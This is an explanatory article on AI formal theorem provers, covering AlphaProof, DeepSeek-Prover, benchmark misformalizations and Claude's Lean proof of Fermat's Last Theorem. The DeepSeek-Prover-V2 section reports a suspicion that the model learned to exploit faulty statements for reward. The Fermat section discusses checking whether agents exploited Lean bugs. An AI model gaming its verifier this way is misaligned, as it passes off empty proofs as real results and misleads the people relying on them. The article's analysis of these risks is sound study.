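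The AlphaProof team deliberately translated each problem in many ways and was as happy with a false statement as with a true one, according to Jason Rute's summary of a talk by DeepMind's David Silver. Rute posted the summary on the Lean chat server, in a discussion of AlphaProof opened by Wieser (2024), *IMO results from Google DeepMind*.

The team tested the translator on fifty past IMO problems and fifty from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the translator succeeded on 60% of the IMO problems with one attempt each, and on 81.3% of those in algebra. If the 60% rate held for the training problems, about 32 million of the 80 million statements were misformalizations. The real number may be quite different, because the training problems varied widely in difficulty.

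Reading all the statements at five minutes each would take 6.7 million hours, or about 3,700 working years, so DeepMind had to find a training method that did not require anyone to read them.

### Searching for a proof

AlphaProof writes its proofs directly in Lean, without first working out an informal argument. It treats a proof as a game in which the position is what remains to be proved and each move is a tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns either an error or the new goals.

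A neural network with three billion parameters guides the search by suggesting tactics for each position and estimating how promising the position is. Hubert and colleagues first trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text, and then on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a position with the tactic a person had used there. After this training, the network could roughly match tactics to goals.

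There are infinitely many possible tactics, so the search samples only a few at a time, six in the published settings. It mostly follows the lines that have gone well, but also tries some it has hardly explored. AlphaZero searched the same way, but proofs need another rule because a tactic can leave several goals, all of which need proofs, whereas a chess move leads to a single new position. The tactic `cases msg` in the one-time-pad example can split a proof in this way. *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of the system's developers, explains that the search scores such a step by its hardest goal, so a tactic that leaves one easy goal and one hopeless one scores badly.

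### Learning from the kernel's verdict

After the early training, the network could only imitate human proofs. It improved by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from a reward. The reward depended on whether Lean accepted the proof, so nobody had to grade the attempts. When Lean accepted a proof, the successful steps went back into the training data, and the network became more likely to suggest similar steps. AlphaProof worked through millions of problems this way in the weeks before the contest.

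A program that Hubert and colleagues call the matchmaker decided which statement to attempt next and how long to search. The first attempt at a statement got 250 simulations, each a single pass through the tree of possible proofs. Every failure raised this number by 17%, up to 16,000, which a statement would reach after about 27 failures. In half of the attempts, the system tried to disprove the statement.

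The matchmaker also gave each statement a weight, which controlled how often it came up. Statements labelled "interesting" had a weight of 1, undecided ones 0.1 and fully proved ones 0.001. Disproved statements had a weight of zero, so they never came up.

### Wrong statements in training and in the contest

Suppose a problem relies on the obvious fact that n − 1 is less than n, and the translator writes:

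```
∀ n : ℕ, n - 1 < n
```

The statement that n − 1 < n for every natural number n is false in Lean. The natural numbers start at 0, so Lean sets 0 − 1 to 0, and 0 is not less than 0. AlphaProof can disprove the statement by taking n = 0. The disproof is a proof of the negation, which the kernel checks like any other proof. The network then learns something true about subtraction in Lean, even though the translator got the problem wrong.

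The network can also learn from a valid proof of a misformalization that happens to be true. If the system can neither prove nor disprove a statement, it wastes some computing time. It does not learn false mathematics in any of these cases. *alphaproof and the imo*, an independent analysis on the blog Lemmata, says that the errors did not matter because DeepMind just needed a lot of problems in Lean.

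Bad translations could still make training less efficient, although every proof would be valid. If many translations contained contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved, AlphaProof would get a lot of practice at finding contradictions, which is little use on a well-posed problem.

In a contest, the same kind of error would be fatal. Problem 1 in 2024 asked for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

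⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers. For α = 2, the sum is n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n. For α = 1 and n = 2, it is 3, which is not a multiple of 2.

If the formal version treated the sum as a real number instead of an integer, every α would qualify, because among the real numbers even 3 is a multiple of 2 (3 = 2 × 1.5). A prover could then show in a few lines that the answer is "all real numbers". The kernel would accept this proof, but a grader who compared it with the original problem would give it no points.

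People at DeepMind translated the contest problems themselves. If the automatic translator had a 60% chance of translating each problem correctly, independently of the others, it would translate all five non-geometry problems correctly about 8% of the time.

### Practising on variants of one problem

AlphaProof kept learning during the contest. For a difficult problem, it generated variants, tried to prove or disprove them, and updated its network with each success until it could solve the original. Problem 2, for example, concerns two positive integers a and b, so a simple variant might set b to 1. Hubert and colleagues call this method test-time reinforcement learning and describe it as learning from millions of related variants.

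A false or irrelevant variant does little damage, for the same reason that a bad training statement does little damage. Only the original problem has to be stated correctly, and it stays fixed.

The following table shows the share of past IMO problems that AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computing. A TPU-day is one day of computing on a single TPU, one of Google's AI chips.

| Method | Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
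|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Test-time learning | 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Test-time learning | 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

DAIR.AI's summary puts the overall gain from test-time learning at about 15 percentage points. But the result in the last row took 1,000 times as much computing as the result in the second, so some of the gain might have come from a longer search rather than from learning.

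The Putnam problems in linear algebra are better evidence that the variants help. Increasing ordinary search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a factor of 360, raised the success rate only from 16.5% to 16.7%. Test-time learning raised it to 27.8% with 50 TPU-days and 38.9% with 500. The sample was probably small, since these percentages would fit 18 problems, with the number solved rising from three to seven.

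### Three proofs and 28 points

The IMO has six problems, each worth seven points, and students work on them in two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof solved Problems 1 and 6, both in algebra, and Problem 2, in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

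Gowers and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, scored the solutions by the contest's rules. They gave full marks to all four, for a total of 28 out of 42. That was one point below the threshold for a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Only five contestants solved Problem 6.

The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. In the discussion that Wieser opened, Kevin Buzzard asked whether this deserved a silver medal, since the students would have solved far more problems in three days. His objection is fair when comparing AlphaProof with a talented teenager, but it doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct.

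All three problems that AlphaProof solved required an answer as well as a proof. In Problem 2, the solver must find every pair of positive integers (a, b) for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. The only such pair is (1, 1), for which both numbers are always 2. The pair (1, 2), for example, fails because the greatest common divisor alternates between 3 and 1.

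The published Lean statements include the answers, but AlphaProof did not receive them in advance. The Lean version of Problem 1 had a gap where the answer belonged. Filling it with "the set of all α with the required property" would be as empty as the answer to the Riemann hypothesis challenge in Comparator's documentation. DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate hundreds of candidate answers to each problem, which AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove. According to a passage from the AlphaProof paper quoted in a thread started by Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, the candidates contained the correct answer to every problem that needed one, including Problem 5, which AlphaProof could not solve.

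The proofs are hard to read. Floris van Doorn, a Lean expert, called them "incredibly ugly" and said he had no idea what some steps were doing. The proof for Problem 2 opens with an induction on the number 12, written as (10)+2, and carries out all of the substantive argument in the base case. For Problem 6, according to *alphaproof and the imo*, AlphaProof seems to have proved nothing general about the functions and instead worked through a very long list of cases. DeepMind's Lean experts added comments to help the public follow the arguments.

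A correct formal proof can produce an error in a different version of the software. In November 2025, Timothy Chow copied a Putnam proof from the paper into Lean and got an error because a tactic in the proof had changed. Wieser pointed him to the version of Lean used in the paper.

### The reading behind the search

People had to write and check six formal statements, five of them in Lean, before the search could start. The search ran for up to three days, following weeks of training on statements that nobody had checked. Two mathematicians then scored the solutions. A search ten times as long would not have given the experts more statements to read.

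The work of stating a problem formally also had little to do with how hard it was to solve. Problem 6 concerns functions f on the rational numbers where, for any x and y, at least one of two equations holds. The solver must find how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take. Only five students solved it, but its formal statement needs little beyond rational numbers, functions and the word "or".

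Problem 5 was easier for the students, and about a third of them got full marks. A snail wants to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column contains more than one. When the snail meets a monster, it learns where that monster is and must start again from the top. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees the snail can get across.

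A child can understand the question, but according to *alphaproof and the imo* the DeepMind team took more than a day to express it in Lean. They had to define exactly what a strategy is. One way is to define it as a rule that gives the next path based on all the earlier attempts and what the snail learned from them. The statement must then specify what it means for such a rule to succeed within a given number of attempts wherever the monsters are.

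Myers, who wrote his own formal version of Problem 5, warned that the statement would be easy to get wrong without also formalizing a solution. He later formalized one, which was longer than any existing IMO proof in Mathlib's archive, and found no mistake in his statement. This tests a statement thoroughly, but it requires writing the proof that the prover was supposed to supply.

The thread *formal-imo (discussion)* concerns DeepMind's collection of past IMO problems in Lean. Wieser explained there that the team had left out a 2012 guessing game because a correct formal version was not worth the time. Myers (2025) guessed in the same thread that he could state a typical "game" problem in an hour or two, but might need several days to formalize its solution.

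Experts also spend time on statements that never get a proof. If stating a problem takes h hours and the prover solves a share p of the problems, the experts spend h/p hours for each result they can accept. If h is 2, then at AlphaProof's best success rates they spend 2/0.726, or about 2.8 hours, for an algebra problem and 2/0.203, or nearly 10 hours, for one in combinatorics. Harder problems take more expert time per accepted result because the prover fails on them more often, though the length of the proof still has no effect.

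One remedy would be to have a model write the statements and experts read only those the prover proves. But a misformalization can make a problem much easier, as in the Problem 1 example, so the prover might well prove the wrong statements first.

The algebra and number theory problems also need almost no definitions beyond those in Mathlib. Buzzard pointed out in 2024 that in his own area of number theory even the statements of the interesting conjectures were well beyond Lean.

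### Grading informal proofs

AlphaProof is no longer the state of the art. At the 2025 IMO, OpenAI announced a gold-medal performance by a language model that wrote its solutions in ordinary language. The model used neither Lean nor other tools and had about as much time as the students (Asher, 2025, *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*). Google DeepMind also used Gemini that year without Lean to check its work.

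Other companies continued to use formal proofs. In *Harmonic*, Meiburg (2025) linked to Lean solutions by the company Harmonic. Myers asked in response whether the company's system had been given the answers as part of the problems. This could matter a great deal, because all five non-geometry problems in 2025 required finding an answer as well as proving it.

Someone has to grade informal solutions. In the discussion begun by Vergo and Rute, Myers argued that the graders should be the officials who marked the students' work on the same problems that year, not the system's developers. He also wanted a limit on the length of what they had to read. He argued that if an AI system made a hundred attempts, it should have to choose the best one without human help.

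Grading a single set of solutions by hand takes little time. If two graders each spend half an hour on a solution (an invented figure), six problems take six hours in total, and just writing the snail problem in Lean could take longer. Grading a hundred attempts at every problem would take 600 hours. AlphaProof's attempts need no such grading, because Lean's kernel rejects the failures. The developers of an informal system must either arrange the 600 hours of grading or rely on the system to select its best attempts.

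As Myers observed, a formal solution is easier to mark, provided that the formal statement is correct and nobody wants to award partial credit. *Nature* described AlphaProof's score as that of a silver medallist, but a student can earn points for a partial solution, whereas Lean's kernel does not accept an unfinished proof.

Myers (2025) published a Lean version of the contest problems in *IMO 2025 problem statements* and urged all the AI groups to use the same statements so that their formal results would be comparable. He later reported that the groups working in Lean either had not known about the organizers' offer of a shared version or had preferred to write their own. If five groups each translate five problems separately, a reader comparing their results has to check 25 statements instead of five.

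## DeepSeek-Prover: training on statements no expert has read

DeepSeek-Prover, a series of open provers from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, learned from formal statements that nobody had read, as AlphaProof did. DeepSeek's papers describe the automatic filters it used instead of human readers, and include enough examples to show what the filters miss.

### Two filters for 870,000 problems

In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected 869,659 problems from websites with school and undergraduate exercises, exams and competitions, mostly in algebra and number theory. They preferred problems with explicit conditions and a clear goal, which need few definitions. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to translate English into Lean, using statements from Mathlib that GPT-4 had turned into ordinary English. The same model then translated the problems, filtered the translations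 and tried to prove those that remained.

The first filter was meant to remove overly simple statements. The model rated each statement from "excellent" to "poor", and Xin and colleagues threw out those with the two lowest grades. They told the model to judge whether a statement would interest the Lean community, using criteria such as relevance to current research, depth, originality and connections with other fields. The model had to translate the Lean code back into English but not compare the result with the original problem, so a statement that mistranslated the problem could get a high grade.

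The filter still helped with training. Xin and colleagues trained one model on high-scoring data and another on the same amount of low-scoring data. They tested both on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems in Lean, mostly from competitions, with half reserved for testing. The model trained on high-scoring data solved 42.6% of the test problems, and the other solved 38.1%.

The second filter looked for contradictory assumptions, from which a prover can prove anything. The paper gives this example of a bad translation:

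```
example (D : ℝ) (h₀ : ∀ a b c : ℝ, a ≠ 0 ∧ b ≠ 0 ∧ c ≠ 0 →
    Matrix.det ![![a, b, c], ![1, 4, 9], ![3, 1, 2]] = D) :
  D ^ 2 = 154
```

The determinant of this matrix is −a + 25b − 11c. Under the assumption `h₀`, it equals the same number D for all nonzero a, b and c. But it is 13 when all three are 1, and 12 when a is 2 and the others are 1. D would have to be both 13 and 12, so `h₀` is contradictory, and one can prove from it that D² is 154 or any other number.

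To find statements whose assumptions contradict each other, the program replaced the conclusion with `False` and asked the model to prove it. `False` can be proved only from contradictory assumptions, so if the model succeeded, the program discarded the statement as useless.

Xin and colleagues also suggest a corrected version, in which the square of the determinant is 154 for any nonzero a, b and c. Its assumptions are consistent, so it would pass the filter, but it is false, because the square is 169 when a, b and c are all 1. The English problem has the same flaw, since it asks for a proof that D² = 154 without fixing a, b and c.

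The filter can also miss a contradiction, either because the model fails to find it or because of its position in the statement. One of the paper's examples of a successful translation is a problem about the function f(x) = x³ − ax − 1. The statement to prove is that if f(x) ≤ 0 only when x is below −1 or above 1, then a = 3. The condition on f(x) can never hold, because f(0) is −1 for every a. The Lean version is faithful to the English, but it puts the impossible condition inside the conclusion, as the first half of an "if … then". Replacing the conclusion with `False` therefore removes the condition too, leaving only the definition of f, which is consistent.

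The two filters left 712,073 statements, or 82% of the original set. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 33 working years.

### Proving a statement or its negation

Xin and colleagues estimated that at least 20% of the statements that passed the filters, more than 140,000, were still incorrect. A prover could use up all its allowed attempts on each false one. The program therefore ran two searches at once, one for a proof of the statement and one for a proof of its negation, and stopped both as soon as either succeeded.

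Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is 100 attempts per statement, that 200 of 1,000 statements are false, and that it takes three attempts to prove a true statement or the negation of a false one. Searching only for proofs of the statements takes 800 × 3 + 200 × 100 = 22,400 attempts. Searching for proofs of both the statements and their negations takes 1,000 × 6 = 6,000, because it adds three attempts for each true statement but saves 94 for each false one.

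If the program followed the paper's notation literally, the method cannot refute a statement that is true for some values and false for others. In that notation, the negated statement keeps the same variables and assumptions and denies only the conclusion. The earlier example, n − 1 < n for natural numbers, fails in Lean only at n = 0. The original statement is therefore false, but so is the negated one, which claims that the inequality fails for every n, so both searches would run to the limit. The corrected determinant statement has the same problem, since the square is 154 for some values and not for others. Refuting either statement takes a counterexample, such as n = 0 for the first.

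Xin and colleagues trained the model on the proofs from both searches, then repeated the process with the improved model. With 128 attempts per problem, its score on the miniF2F test problems rose from 34.0% to 46.3% over the rounds. The final dataset had about 8 million formal statements with proofs. In a separate comparison, a model trained on Mathlib alone scored 31.2%, while one trained on the translated statements scored 42.6%.

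### Consistent, provable and wrong

Xin and colleagues also tested the prover on FIMO, a benchmark of 148 formalized problems from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It proved five, and the paper prints two of these proofs, but neither solves the original problem.

The first problem concerns a function f from the positive integers to the positive integers. For all x and y, the numbers x, f(y) and f(y + f(x) − 1) are the sides of a genuine triangle, and the solver has to show that f(x) = x. The Lean version uses the natural numbers, which include 0. When x = 0, each of the other two sides must be longer than the other, so the assumptions are contradictory. The printed proof starts by setting x to 0. Trying to prove `False` from the assumptions could have caught this error.

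The second problem asks for a proof that, for every positive integer n, there is a fraction a/b with 0 < b ≤ √n + 1 and

√n ≤ a/b ≤ √(n + 1).

For n = 2, the fraction a/b must lie between √2 (about 1.41) and √3 (about 1.73), and 3/2 works. But the Lean version uses whole-number square roots and whole-number division, both of which round down. Both roots become 1, so 1/1 satisfies the condition. The prover used the same approach for every n, taking b = 1 and letting a be √n rounded down.

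The assumptions here are consistent, the statement is true, and the kernel correctly accepted the proof. But the olympiad problem is still unsolved, and no search for a contradiction or a disproof would reveal this, because both tests use only the formal statement. To find a misformalization like this one, a person or a program has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

The FIMO statements came from a published benchmark, not from DeepSeek's translator. Proving even the trivial one counts as solving an olympiad problem on that benchmark.

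### Learning from Lean and from subgoals

Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) trained the next version, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, with reinforcement learning. They chose about 4,500 statements that their model could prove on some attempts but not on others. The model wrote 32 proofs of each, and every proof earned 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. Training then favoured the proofs that scored above their group's average. If all 32 had failed or all had succeeded, their scores would have been identical and training could not have favoured any of them, so the statements had to be of middling difficulty.

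The same paper describes a way to save part of a failed proof. The model writes a complete proof, and Lean finds the first error. The program cuts the proof there, adds a note stating what remains to be proved, and has the model continue. A tree search decides which partial proofs to extend. Since complete proofs are rare, the search also rewards attempts that reach a position no earlier attempt has reached.

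*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) divided the work between two models. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, planned a proof in ordinary language and wrote it in Lean as a series of subgoals, each with `sorry` in place of its proof. A smaller model with seven billion parameters then tried to prove each subgoal.

One of the published problems, from the 1992 Olympiad, shows the format. The task is to prove that if 1 < p < q < r are integers and (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1, then (p, q, r) is (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15). The outline has four subgoals: p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3, r ≥ 4, and the conclusion itself. The proof of each can use the ones before it, so q ≥ 3 follows from p ≥ 2 and p < q.

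Ren and colleagues looked for problems that the small prover could not solve directly but whose subgoals it could all prove. They joined the proofs of the subgoals into a complete proof and attached DeepSeek-V3's plan. They first trained the final model, which has 671 billion parameters, on a few hundred such examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward proofs that Lean accepted. They also used the subgoals as extra, easier training problems.

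Nobody needs to check the subgoals because, as with the lemmas of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a badly chosen one wastes time but cannot make the final theorem false. In Zulip Chat Archive's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a discussion on the Lean chat server, Auguste Poiroux pointed out a "super long Lean proof" of the 1992 problem. The proof runs from page 23 to page 32 of the DeepSeek-Prover V2 report, while the problem's statement takes three lines.

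### Scores on miniF2F and PutnamBench

PutnamBench is a harder benchmark of formal problems from the Putnam competition.

| System | Date | miniF2F test problems | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover | May 2024 | 52.0% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | August 2024 | 63.5% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 88.9% | 49 of 658 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | July 2026 | 100% | 587 of 672 |

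Leanstral 1.5 is an open model from the French company Mistral, which reported the model's benchmark scores itself. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs*, only Aleph Prover, a closed system, scores higher on PutnamBench. The best open result on that benchmark rose from 7% to 87% in little more than a year.

Version 2 solved 88.9% of the 244 test problems with up to 8,192 attempts at each, or as many as 2 million attempts in total. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 82.4%.

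Several people questioned some of the accepted proofs. The count of 49 solutions was DeepSeek's own until someone else validated it, and George Tsoukalas, who handled the PutnamBench leaderboard, asked DeepSeek for the proofs so that he could check them. In a discussion with Vergo, Rute wrote that some of the published PutnamBench solutions had a bug that `#print axioms` would catch. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organization Epoch AI, also had concerns about these proofs and about possible misformalizations.

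Another exchange in the discussion by Vergo and Rute was about a miniF2F problem with a faulty formal statement. Version 2 had apparently used the fault to prove it, while Kimina-Prover, a rival system, had not solved it. Thomas Zhu suggested that version 2 might have learned during reinforcement learning to recognize and exploit such errors. One example can't establish this, but it is plausible because a proof from contradictory assumptions earns the same reward of 1 as a real solution and is often much easier to find.

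### Correcting the benchmark

The miniF2F problems are short and mostly need only school mathematics, and many research groups had used their Lean statements by 2025. The statements were still not close to perfect, which suggests that reading a statement is not enough to make it reliable.

Ren and colleagues started from a version that the Kimina team had already revised, and still corrected three statements. One was supposed to express that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Misplaced brackets had turned the left-hand side into

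(0 + 2 + 4 + … + 2(n − 1)) + 1,

which for n = 3 is 7 instead of 9. In another, the letter n appeared twice as the name of a variable, so the condition n = 3 applied to a different n from the one in the formula.

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) then compared all 488 Lean statements with their English versions and changed more than 300 of them. Many of the changes restored difficulty that the Lean versions had removed. For example, one problem gives the infinitely nested root √(x + √(x + …)) = 9 and asks for a proof that x = 72. The Lean version required only a proof that 9 = √(x + 9), which leaves out the last step.

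Sixteen statements were unprovable as written. One of them assumes that r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3 and concludes that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. This is correct with the cube root that schools teach, where the cube root of −8 is −2. Mathlib defines powers of negative numbers differently, to suit more advanced mathematics, and its value for (−8)^(1/3) is 1. Some negative values of r therefore satisfy the assumption but not the conclusion. A reader who knew the problem well but not this convention would probably have approved the statement.

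The corrections lowered most of the scores. With 32 attempts per problem, the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 68.1% of the corrected test problems, down from 73.4% of the originals. On the 45 test problems that Ospanov and colleagues classed as excessively simplified, it solved 27, down from 37. But it solved five of the 13 test problems that had been unprovable before the corrections. Because of those 13, no sound prover could score 100% on the original test set, so Leanstral's result must come from a repaired version.

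If reading each shared statement took ten minutes, an invented figure, reading all 488 would take about 81 hours, and every later prover could use the corrected set. But the 300 changes suggest that one reading may not be enough. In the formula for the expert checking cost, a second careful reader doubles s, the time spent on the statement, and perhaps also D, the time spent on its definitions.

### A model as the reader

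Language models can also compare a formal statement with its English original. Usually, one model translates the Lean code back into English, and a second model judges whether the result means the same thing as the original. Ospanov and colleagues applied this procedure to Herald, a system that translates mathematics into Lean. The automated judge approved about 97% of Herald's translations of miniF2F, while Lean experts approved about 66%.

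The comparison is not quite fair to the judge, because Herald made up to 128 attempts at each problem but the experts looked only at the first one that Lean could read. When Herald had one attempt, the judge approved 49.6% of the test problems, fewer than the 55.3% the experts approved. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that more attempts give the judge more chances to approve a wrong translation. For example, if it approved 5% of wrong translations and its mistakes were independent, it would approve at least one of 128 wrong translations 99.9% of the time. An automated judge may be useful for sorting translations, but a program that keeps trying until the judge approves will tend to find wrong translations that the judge accepts.

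*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a later DeepSeek paper, describes a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and a verifier trained to check whole proofs for errors. A further check, called meta-verification, tests whether the reported errors are real, which greatly reduces false alarms. Training rewards the proof-writing model for finding and fixing errors in its own proofs. As the proofs become harder to check, DeepSeek uses more computing power for verification and trains the verifier further on the resulting verdicts, without human labels.

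This approach currently covers more mathematics than Lean. It needs no formal statement, so there is nothing to misformalize, and nobody has to spend a day defining a strategy for the Olympiad's snail problem. It can also work in fields where Mathlib lacks the definitions.

However, the verifier's approval is much weaker evidence than the kernel's. The verifier has more chances to miss an error in a long proof, and running it again doesn't help if it repeats the same mistake. Its mistakes can also enter its own training data, whereas training doesn't change what Lean's kernel accepts. An expert who needs to be certain still has to read the proof, perhaps guided by the verifier's comments, so the time an expert spends checking still grows with the proof's length.

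## Fermat's Last Theorem and the Stacks Project: one statement against thousands

In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies announced Lean formalizations of similar size. On 4 September, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines. In November, Axiom Math announced that it had translated the Stacks Project, a huge reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines. To accept the first, an expert has to read one line, the statement of the theorem. The second contains thousands of definitions and statements, any of which may be misformalized.

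### Eleven days and 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's announcement, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, describes how hard that proof was to check. Wiles presented an earlier version in June 1993. Two months into an intensive review by several mathematicians, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed about a year, and help from his former student Richard Taylor, to repair it.

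Dozens of copies, or agents, of Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked in parallel to write the Lean proof between 7 and 17 August 2026. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people on the team occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, adds that they duplicated work. About 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof come from these attempts.

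The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform designed by its researcher Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the platform divides up a proof. Each theorem has a "card" with its statement in Lean and a description in ordinary language, and nobody can edit the statement after publication. An agent can prove the theorem directly or submit a proof-sketch, which derives it from other cards, some of which may be unproved. The paper's example is Hao Huang's theorem about the corners of a high-dimensional cube, which follows from three lemmas, mostly about matrices. Once an agent has shown this, each lemma becomes a separate task that another agent can take up without compiling the main theorem. When the last lemma is proved, the platform marks the main theorem as proved too.

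The links between cards form a dependency graph, which the Claude agents used to decide what to attempt next. Contributors to the Liquid Tensor Experiment had divided their work in a similar way with `sorry`, but they edited shared files. With dozens of agents and millions of lines, each change to a shared file could force Lean to recompile everything that depended on it. Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so an agent needs only the statements of the cards it uses.

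The agents proved about 30,300 theorems. The final proof uses 29,511 of them, along with about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files. Agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, which caught several false ones, but these reviews could also miss errors. On the last morning, one agent reported that it had approved a false lemma and that another agent had found the counterexample by computing a case the first had only reasoned about.

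### Why nobody has to read the intermediate theorems

Mathlib already had a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. With its abbreviations written out, it comes to one line:

```
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The reader has to know what natural numbers, addition and powers are. The line excludes zero because Lean's natural numbers include it, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. It requires n to be at least 3 because 3² + 4² = 5². It contains no subtraction, division or roots, so the conventions for those operations, which caused errors in several olympiad statements, don't affect it.

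The proof needs much more. It assumes that there is a counterexample whose exponent is a prime number p, and uses it to build the Frey curve,

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

The Frey curve, built from a supposed counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, is an elliptic curve. Every elliptic curve has a "mod p representation", which describes the symmetries of certain points on it. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that the Frey curve's representation does not break up into simpler pieces. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, meaning it corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function of complex numbers. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then yields a modular form of a very restricted kind, "weight 2 and level 2". There are no forms of that kind, so the counterexample cannot exist.

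To carry this out, Claude had to define modular curves, Hecke algebras, Néron models and much else that Mathlib lacked. None of these definitions appears in the final theorem statement. If Claude had defined "modular" so loosely that every elliptic curve qualified, Wiles's step would have been trivial, but Ribet's step would have had to start from a property that every curve has, and the agents could not have proved it without supplying the missing mathematics there. A bad definition can move the difficulty to another part of the proof but can't remove it, because the kernel checks the whole argument from the axioms to a final statement that people fixed in advance.

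Claude proved narrow versions of the famous theorems, and the project's documentation warns against citing its results named after Ribet, Wiles, Mazur, or Langlands and Tunnell as formalizations of the general theorems. This makes no difference to Fermat's theorem, but a number theorist who wanted to use the Lean version of Ribet's theorem for something else would first have to read its statement closely. Someone who only wants to know whether Fermat was right can skip all 29,511 theorem statements, which would take about 4,900 hours, or nearly three working years, to read at ten minutes each.

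Prove2Me applies the same principle to other projects. The person who starts a "mission" must confirm each statement in its core, which consists of the main theorem, the definitions it rests on, and a list of milestone lemmas. Agents may add any other lemmas without human review. Strictly, the milestones don't need human review either. Chen and colleagues include them because agents working separately tend to formalize the same lemma in incompatible ways, and an agreed version prevents this. The time people spend on milestones is therefore part of the work of producing the proof, unless somebody later wants to use a milestone for its own sake.

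### How Anthropic and Buzzard checked the proof

Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved at about 10 p.m. on 17 August, but the proof had not yet been fully checked. The platform compiles each proof against only the statements of the cards it uses. If two cards relied on each other, both could pass although neither had a real proof. About 25 minutes later, a Claude agent told the team that the result was still "pending the independent re-check".

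The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform, and a day later built them as a single Lean project. The build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms, and it derives Mathlib's statement from the version on the platform. The proof then passed comparator. The second checker, nanoda, also accepted every declaration, after small published changes to make nanoda run faster.

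Kevin Buzzard, who leads the project at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem, checked the proof himself. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he congratulated Anthropic on finishing the last item in Freek Wiedijk's twenty-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalize. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he compiled the code, ran the standard checking tool and looked for signs of cheating. Researchers had recently found bugs in Lean, and an agent that exploited one could in principle prove anything. Buzzard asked an AI agent to flag every line of the project that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines it returned, which defined a convenience tactic, and concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely.

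Buzzard relied on an agent to pick out the lines, so he would have missed any trick the agent missed. Comparator and the two kernels provide stronger evidence, since they don't depend on anyone noticing something odd. But his inspection shows how little of a 13-million-line project an expert may choose to read, even when looking for fraud. The Next Web does not report how long the inspection took. A clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores, which limits who can repeat the check.

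Buzzard thinks we learn almost nothing about mathematics from the result, because he was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct. But he was impressed by the many layers of the formal proof. In a statement that Anthropic published, he said these layers showed that AI-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on.

### What Claude took from the Imperial College project

Buzzard's project has funding until September 2029, according to its own description, Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*. Claude adapted 106 files from the project and from flt-regular, an older Lean proof of the theorem for certain exponents. Claude's opening reduction from Fermat's equation towards the Frey curve also follows the Imperial blueprint, *A Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*. So people had contributed mathematics to the proof, though not during the run.

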